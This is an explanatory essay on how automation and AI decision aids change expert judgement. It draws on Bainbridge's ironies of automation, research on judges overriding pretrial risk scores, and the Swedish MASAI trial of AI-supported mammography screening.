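# How automated decision systems change the role of human expert judgement

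## What experts do, and which parts of it a machine can take over

Judges, radiologists, airline pilots, plant operators and software engineers are all paid to decide what to do about particular cases, and machines now do some of the deciding in all of these jobs. An automated decision system is software or machinery that gathers information, analyses it, recommends a choice or acts on it in place of a person. It can be as small as an alarm on a boiler or as large as an AI agent that writes and releases a program. Researchers study whether experts still use their own judgement once such a system is in place, what they still decide, and whether the results get better or worse.

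Expert judgement here means a trained person's assessment of a case, including noticing when the usual rule does not fit. The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s. A fairly reliable formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. "Broken leg" has since become the name for a case in which a person correctly spots a machine's error.

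Sometimes experts have no rule to follow. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes the operators of the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, who had lost all electrical power and with it every means of monitoring or controlling the cooling. The written procedures did not apply, so the operators improvised. For example, they ran sensors on car batteries to find out what state the plant was in.

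### Four stages of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so the phrase "automating a decision" is too imprecise to be useful.

A navigation app does nearly all of the information gathering (the car's position, the traffic ahead) and analysis (how long each route will take) for a driver. It does perhaps half of the choosing, since it highlights one route and leaves two others on the screen. The driver does all of the steering. In a car with cruise control and no map, the roles are nearly reversed. The machine holds the speed, while the driver gathers the information, analyses it and chooses what the speed should be.

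Sheridan and William Verplank published an older scale for choosing and acting in 1978, with ten levels. At the lowest level the computer offers no help. At the next three levels it lists the options, then narrows them, then suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. At level seven it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level ten it acts without regard to the person. The step from five to six probably matters most, because if a distracted supervisor does nothing, the machine goes ahead instead of waiting for approval.

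"Degree of automation" covers both how much of the task the machine does and how independently it does it. Some human-factors researchers doubt that the four-stage model predicts how operators behave in real plants, where the work involves more than information processing. The model is still useful for describing which part of a job has moved to the machine. The 2000 paper starts from a point that its critics would accept, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

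### Substitution and amplification

Substitution means that the machine takes over the decision from the expert. Amplification means that the expert and the machine together decide better than the expert alone, or handle more cases just as well. To tell which has happened, and whether it was a good idea, we have to compare the expert alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formalises this comparison by measuring the error of the human (L_H), the AI (L_AI) and the team (L_HAI) on one set of cases with known right answers. The team achieves complementarity if L_HAI is smaller than both L_H and L_AI.

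Error rates can be compared fairly only if they are measured on the same cases. If a machine clears the easy files and passes the hard ones to an expert, the expert's error rate will rise even though the expert is as good as before.

The more common fault is leaving out the machine-alone comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments in which people worked with generative AI. They use "augmentation" to mean that the combination beats the human alone, and "synergy" to mean that it beats the better of the human alone and the AI alone. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, the combination beat the human alone by 0.53 on Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two. The same researchers'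 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, with values of 0.64 and −0.23.

The effect of combining a human with an AI seems to depend heavily on which is better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, combining them gained 0.46 over the best alone where the human was better, and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. In these experiments, people made good use of a weaker AI but tended to worsen the results of a stronger one. It is unclear how far this applies to any particular workplace, because the results varied enormously from study to study, some participants were crowdworkers, and the pooled estimates leave out slow effects such as loss of skill.

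Synergy does occur, though. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stocking decisions against fixed runs of customer demand. With a language model's proposal in front of them they scored 0.5338 on average, against 0.4842 for the better of person and model working separately, a gain of about 10 percent. (Everyone, including the people and the model working "alone", already had the advice of a conventional optimisation algorithm. What counts as alone is partly up to the experimenter.)

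In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out what synergy requires. They sort every case by whether the human's first judgement, the machine's output and the final decision were right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. To see why this sorting helps, suppose that two experts, A and B, each get 80 cases in 100 right alone, that a machine alone gets 85, and that each expert then works with the machine.

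| Who was right at first | Cases | Finally right, expert A | Finally right, expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the expert | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the machine | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 83 |

Expert A working with the machine does better than either A or the machine alone. Expert B working with the machine gets three more cases right than B alone but two fewer than the machine alone, so B has been amplified, but the cases would still be better left to the machine.

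The difference comes from overrides, which are a person's decisions to depart from what the system recommends or does. If nobody changes an answer that the human and machine agree on, the team beats the machine exactly when good overrides outnumber bad ones. A made 8 good overrides and 3 bad ones, while B made 3 good and 5 bad. By the same reasoning, the team beats the expert when the expert accepts more of the machine's corrections than of its errors (12 against 2 for A, 10 against 7 for B).

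None of this can be inferred from the two accuracy figures, 80 and 85. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem that a rule for combining two judgements cannot in general reach synergy if it uses only each party's overall accuracy, so someone has to judge case by case. Their analysis of seven clinical studies also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people corrected the machine less when it was much stronger than they were, and the synergy could disappear.

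People can also die when a human wrongly overrides an automated system. Feary and Roth recount the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in which a crew received conflicting instructions from their cockpit collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller. The crew followed the controller's instruction, which was wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why a competent expert would end up like B. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied process plants.

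She begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which may not make up a sensible job. They are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a novice. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual.

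It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People retrieve such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing what follows, so lectures are a poor substitute. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act on an alarm immediately has no time to do so.

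Operators would struggle even if they only had to watch the system and call someone more skilled when needed. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller makes monitoring harder because it compensates for a developing fault, which hides the fault until it can no longer be controlled.

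Bainbridge's last argument is that the operator cannot check the machine's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to do the job better than the operator, faster and with more variables in view. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should apply. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training people.

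Much of this is empirical prediction and could turn out false. The predictions are that unaided skill decays under automation, that people who have only been watching take over more slowly and less well, that attention to a quiet display lapses after half an hour, and that a second generation of operators, who never ran the plant by hand, will do worse than the first. Bainbridge had experimental evidence for the half-hour limit on attention, but for the claim about generations she reports only "some concern". Later researchers have tested skill loss among doctors and measured how performance changes as the machine does more of the task.

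The claim that the monitor's task is impossible is a logical argument that holds only if the person and the machine do the same task from the same information. That assumption is probably the argument's weakest point, because it is often false. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a finished sudoku. The expert may also know about something the machine has no sensor for, such as a broken leg. In either case, the monitor has useful work to do.

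Her own paper also cites evidence that automation can help judgement. In one set of experiments, people controlling a single simple process did better by hand, but in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, pilots facing an emergency with their own aircraft planned more deeply when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think.

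Bainbridge suggests that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she thinks it should be automatic. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

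### Names for what goes wrong

Several of these troubles have acquired names, which people often mix up.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a doctor may correctly spot a tumour on a scan but drop the finding because the software did not mark it. Campagner and colleagues classify this outcome as "human right, machine wrong, final decision wrong".

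Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. The operator who fills in the hourly log without noticing that the temperature is climbing has become complacent. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, which concerns what a person concludes rather than where their attention goes. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It therefore seems to be a fairly reasonable way of rationing effort rather than laziness, though it occasionally leads to serious failures.

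The out-of-the-loop problem is that people intervene more slowly and less well after a period of only watching a machine work. For example, a driver who has let the car steer for forty minutes and must suddenly take the wheel first has to work out which lane a nearby lorry is in.

Deskilling happens when an expert becomes less able to work unaided after using automation regularly. For example, a taxi driver who has followed a navigation app for years may no longer be able to cross the city when the phone dies. Deskilling lasts until the person has practised again, whereas the out-of-the-loop problem passes once the person has caught up with the situation.

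An undocumented assumption is a condition that a system needs to work safely but nobody has written down for the people who approve, operate or maintain it. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose design assumed that its O-ring seals would fail independently of each other. Tests had refuted this many years before the fatal flight, but nobody had updated the database at the NASA centre where the launch decision was made.

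Writing down when an automated system should not be used may not be enough. A Boeing 737-800 that crashed on approach to Amsterdam in 2009 had a failed radar altimeter, and Feary and Roth stress that the crew knew it. But the crew did not realise that the faulty readings were also feeding the autothrottle, which cut the thrust until the aircraft stalled. Boeing had a written recommendation against using the associated autothrottle for a landing in that condition, but it did not regard the fault as a safety hazard, so it did not include the recommendation in training or alerts.

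### Assumptions that were false and assumptions that expired

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distinguishes between assumptions that were wrong from the start and those that became wrong over time. Boeing made the first kind when it assumed that its 787 would have one lithium-ion battery event in 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 flight hours.

A safe system can become unsafe when its operation or surroundings no longer match what its designers assumed. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas release in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history, depended on a refrigeration unit to keep a toxic chemical cool. Staff later switched the unit off, most likely to save money, and someone raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning as well. An air traffic system can become unsafe without anyone cutting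 corners, because the sky gets more crowded than its designers allowed for. Moving a system to a new setting can make it unsafe overnight. *Proven In Use* (2019), a post on the safety of autonomous vehicles, warns that a component's good record counts in a new use only if the new conditions are close enough to the old ones.

A careful review before launch can in principle catch an assumption that is already false, but one that becomes false later will pass, so somebody has to keep checking for as long as the system runs. Leveson proposes listing the assumptions on which safety depends and identifying a warning sign for each. To decide which ones to watch, she would ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than estimate the probability that it will.

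A designer who relies on an operator to take over from the machine is assuming that the operator has the skill to do it. If Bainbridge is right, that assumption may be true in the first year, when the operators are people who used to run the plant by hand, but false by the fifteenth, even if nobody has changed the machine.

### Four questions for any case

- What did the machine take over? The answer should name the stage and say how freely the machine acts there. "AI-assisted" can describe a coloured box on a scan or a decision that no person looks at.
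- What did the expert still do? Job descriptions are a poor guide to this. The minutes or seconds that the expert spends on each case, and the number of overrides, say more.
- What did the designers and managers assume, about the machine, its surroundings and the people using it? It matters who wrote the assumption down, who read it, and whether it was false or had expired.
- What did anyone measure? Few studies compare expert, machine and team on the same cases, and a trial that ends after a month cannot detect a skill that takes a year to fade.

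## Judges with a risk score: does overriding the formula help?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail. Dozens of jurisdictions now give the judge a risk score and a recommendation. Judges can ignore both and often do. Bail is therefore one of the few settings where researchers can examine thousands of overrides by professionals to see whether they helped.

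### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists have argued over a version of this question since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert reads a file of facts about a person, perhaps talks to the person, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a clerk puts the facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would fail a training course or break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled well over a hundred such studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas usually matched or beat the experts, who were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

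Part of the explanation is that people, unlike a formula, can give different answers when given the same facts. Feedback probably matters too. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment, but the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Judges rarely get such immediate feedback, and they never learn whether the people they jail would have reoffended if released.

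Meehl thought experts should sometimes override the formula, but his broken-leg exception is demanding. A broken leg is easy to verify, almost settles whether someone will go to the cinema, and is too rare for the formula to include. An interviewer's feeling that a man seems evasive has none of these features. Meehl worried that experts who were allowed to look for broken legs would find far too many, and would lose more accuracy on the false ones than they gained on the real ones. Whether that happens in a particular job has to be tested.

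### What the judge sees, and what nobody sees

The main randomised trials use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, scientists funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built the PSA from past data on criminal history, new crimes and missed court dates. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, reports that the weights seem to come from an ordinary logistic regression, rounded to make scoring easy.

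The judge gets two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its resources and tolerance for risk, turns these into a recommendation. The recommendation therefore combines a prediction with a local policy choice, and a judge may disagree with either. This is level four on the ten-level scale of automation, because the machine suggests one option and the person decides.

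The predictions are better than chance, but not by much. If we pick one released defendant who got into trouble and one who did not, a score with no predictive value would rank the first as riskier half of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial scores, including the PSA, did so between 64 and 73 percent of the time.

It is harder to measure how good the judges are, because outcomes exist only for people whom a judge released. If a judge jails someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, nobody ever finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They cannot simply assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have seen something in the file that the score left out. (If judges are any good at spotting broken legs, the jailed people really were riskier.)

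In a 2018 study of bail in New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues largely avoided the problem that no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were far more lenient than others. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have jailed, so those people's outcomes are on record. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until the total jailed matched a strict judge's, and compared the crime committed by those still free in each case. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about what would have happened on release.

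The algorithm could have cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges tended to release risky people who faced a minor charge and to treat safe people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their day-to-day inconsistency.

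These are simulations, and no court has tried the policy. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about the judges' goals, and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Handing the formula only the decisions where such mistakes occurred was an improvement. Whether handing it every decision would be better depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

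### Overrides in one city

Kleinberg's study compares judges with an algorithm, but does not cover what happens when judges see a score and depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's score recommended jail for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges released 54 percent of those defendants and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

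Judges might override the score because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers intended, which is a difference in policy. But a judge who thinks the score has ranked people in the wrong order is claiming to predict better than it does. Angelova and colleagues test this claim by comparing each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

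Some of those low scorers were in jail, so their conduct has to be estimated. Within a given shift, judges received cases almost at random, and they differed in how many low scorers they released. Suppose that judges who released 80 percent of a low-scoring group saw misconduct among 13 percent of those released, and that judges who released 90 percent saw 14 percent. Extending a straight line through those two points to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimate of 15 percent for the whole group. The method depends on the line staying roughly straight, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line does not have to extend far.

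The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the score on both accuracy and racial fairness.

### How often must an override be right?

Suppose judges handle 1,000 defendants and override the score slightly less often than judges in the city do. The score recommends jail for 160 defendants and release for 840. If released, 30 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second would miss court or commit a new offence. If the judges always followed the score, 126 defendants (15 percent of 840) would do so.

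If the judge releases 80 people who would be jailed under the score, and jails 80 who would be released under it, the release rate stays the same, so the comparison is fair. An override is right if the person released behaves well, or if the person jailed would have misbehaved.

| How the judge picks | Would misbehave, of the 80 released | Would misbehave, of the 80 jailed | Right overrides, of 160 | Incidents |
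|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random within each group | 24 | 12 | 68 | 138 |
| Just well enough to break even | 18 | 18 | 80 | 126 |
| Better than the score | 14 | 22 | 88 | 118 |

Overrides break even when exactly half of them are right, whatever the numbers, as long as the judge jails as many people as the score would. Random overrides in this example are right 42.5 percent of the time, so the judge does not need to be much better than random. But the score has already sorted people by risk, so the judge has to find people in the low-risk group who are at least as dangerous as those released from the high-risk group.

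If the judge also wants to change how many people go to jail, counting correct decisions is no longer enough. Somebody has to decide how many unnecessary detentions are worth one prevented incident. For example, if an unnecessary detention is a third as bad as an incident, jailing an extra person is justified when their risk of an incident exceeds 25 percent.

### What the better judges knew

The good and bad judges in the mid-Atlantic city had similar experience and politics, overrode the score about equally often, and did so for people who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

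The better and worse judges differed in their use of information that the score ignored. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts available to the score. The better judges made better decisions than the model of their group, so the other information they used must have helped. The worse judges did worse than their model, as did the judges Kleinberg studied.

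The report judges receive from the pretrial services agency includes details of the charge, where the defendant lives, and an officer's notes on aggravating factors such as a threat to a witness. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors, which predict a good deal. They also became harsher with low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the worse judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

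An estimated one in ten or so judges use their discretion well, but the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify which ones, so courts could not reliably give discretion to those judges alone. Some of the worse judges may have been pursuing other aims, though the law in that city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

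### Giving judges a score, at random

The first randomised trial of a risk score in court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner, who acts as the judge at first hearings, saw the PSA and its recommendation in only a random half of them. The commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, covers 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of the trial. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. Nobody can observe the first kind of error directly. But because assignment was random, the half of cases with the score and the half without it contain the same proportion of people who would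 have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges with the score give signature bonds to three more such people per hundred cases, they must be imposing three fewer unnecessary cash bails. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in error rates between the two halves without knowing either rate.

Seeing the recommendation did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. It did make them somewhat more likely to agree with the recommendation, with disagreement falling from about 30 percent of cases to 25 percent.

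Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed, whereas in the two earlier studies the algorithm did better than most judges. Much of this difference may come from where the county set its threshold. In counts from an earlier version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, judges without the score imposed cash bail in 25 percent of cases, while the score recommended it in 36 to 37 percent. A harsher rule will produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people just as well. Angelova's method removes this effect by holding the release rate fixed, but the Dane County comparison doesn't adjust for it. The studies also involved different scores, judges and cities.

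The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found no benefit either. There were new arrests or citations in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it, and no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. The report offers two tentative explanations: the PSA did not separate risky from safe people well in Dane County, and bail did little to change behaviour. It estimates that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision, which would limit what even a perfect judge could achieve.

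*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) builds on this second point. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released without bail, not whether bail would make a difference. Bail may keep one high-scoring person out of trouble and do nothing for another, and for some people it may even be counterproductive. The paper proposes scores that account for what would happen under each possible decision, and uses a second randomised trial, in four Utah counties, to show how such scores could change the evaluation of a policy.

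Utah judges mostly overrode the PSA to be harsher, while judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, mostly overrode it to be more lenient. In cases where the PSA would recommend release without cash bail, the Utah judges imposed cash bail about 80 percent of the time when they couldn't see the score and about 72 percent of the time when they could. The difference between the two places suggests that many overrides reflect local custom more than knowledge of the particular defendant.

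In none of these places do judges seem to suffer much from automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, citing a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. Recommendations still have some effect. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. A judge who releases someone against advice may take all the blame if it goes badly, but can share it if the advice was to release.

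### When the score itself is broken

The best-known evidence in favour of human overrides comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff use a score that estimates the risk to the child to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

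These workers seem to have done what most of the judges could not, likely in part because they could check the data. The fault affected inputs about a family's previous contact with child welfare, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that the workers could look up the correct information in the county's data systems. Like a broken leg, a mismatch between the record and the score is a definite fact that clearly matters. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually had only hints, such as an address or an unsettling charge. An organisation that wants useful overrides should probably give its staff their own access to the underlying records and enough time to read them.

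The advantage may not hold when the score works as intended. People who are good at noticing corrupted inputs may still be poor at improving on a sound prediction. Both skills are called oversight, but a court or agency could easily have one without the other.

### Other kinds of work

Results from bail and child welfare might be peculiar to those jobs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from more than 100 experiments. Combining people with AI helped when people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better. The combination also tended to lose ground when the task was choosing between options, and did better when it was creating something, such as text. Bail is a choice between options, and in the mid-Atlantic city the algorithm was better than most of the judges, so the poor record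 of overrides there is roughly what we would expect from the meta-analysis.

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, on generative AI, adds a more hopeful finding. Results were better when the person and the AI divided the task between them than when they did not. This comparison is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the task may also have differed in other ways.

In a court, dividing the work might mean that judges use the score only in certain cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched their Dane County data for the best rule of this kind. The rule they found would show the score only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks. It would have lowered the rate of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point. Radiologists have tried dividing cases with AI on a much larger scale, as the next section describes.

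### Laws that require a human

European law often requires a human in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. (A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and criminal justice authorities.)

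Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions, and disregard or reverse the output. These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

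Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that people often cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, and that when they can't, a rule requiring human oversight provides "a false sense of security". The rule may also do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and then escape accountability when the check fails. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

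The bail evidence supports Green's premise, although the judges failed by overriding the formula too freely rather than by deferring to it. The Allegheny study is evidence against the premise, of the kind Green wants agencies to produce.

Defenders of human judges can reply that prediction is only part of the job. A judge can give reasons that the defendant may challenge, and answers to a higher court. A judge can also weigh things that a risk score leaves out, such as whether a parent will lose their home because of a few weeks in jail. On this view, a court might reasonably accept somewhat worse predictions in exchange for these benefits.

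The strength of this reply depends on what judges do in practice. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Utah had no hearing at this stage, and the judge worked from a file and recorded the decision in an online system. Judges seem to give little reasoning in either procedure.

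A departure from the score is not necessarily a mistake, especially in sentencing, where the law lets judges consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. But judges in the Virginia study also departed from the recommendations based on the defendant's age, marital status and employment, generally towards leniency. They also gave Black defendants longer sentences.

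## Breast cancer screening: sharing the reading between radiologists and AI

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually about every two years. A radiologist looks for signs of cancer and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Screening programmes eventually find out about most of their errors, because further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a missed cancer usually causes symptoms later or shows up at the next screening. Courts never learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved, so a machine's effect on expert decisions is much easier to measure in screening than in bail.

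Radiologists find cancer in only five or six of every thousand women at a given screening, so they spend most of their time on normal images. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading.

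Double reading varies from place to place. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide together. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI.

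In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they read the images first without and then with marks on the suspicious areas. Transpara also flagged the riskiest 1 percent of examinations. A radiologist always made the final decision, but had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

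Lång and colleagues give a breakdown for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Marks shown | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | No | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | Yes | 208 | 14 |

Three-quarters of the examinations had scores of 1 to 7 and accounted for only six of the 244 cancers found. (A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed is not in the table.)

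Transpara automatically determines how many radiologists will read an examination, but its assessment of what the images show is only advisory.

The researchers expected the scores to bias the radiologists and wanted to "take advantage of the bias". A radiologist who knows that an examination scored 2 will probably be less inclined to recall the woman, which should reduce false alarms. One who knows that it scored 10 will look more carefully and be more inclined to recall her.

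*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) adds the results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
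| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers is too large to attribute to chance (the 95 percent confidence interval is 9 to 51 percent).

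### Why interval cancers are the stronger test

Finding more cancers does not necessarily make a screening programme better. Some cancers would never have harmed the woman, especially low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Finding more of these raises the detection rate but leads to treatment that the women did not need.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30 percent of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, and they tend to be aggressive. Some grew quickly after the screening and others were invisible on the mammogram. But in 20 to 30 percent of cases, reviewers found highly suspicious signs when they re-examined the earlier mammogram. If AI helps radiologists catch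 the dangerous cancers, interval cancers should become less common. In *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval-cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

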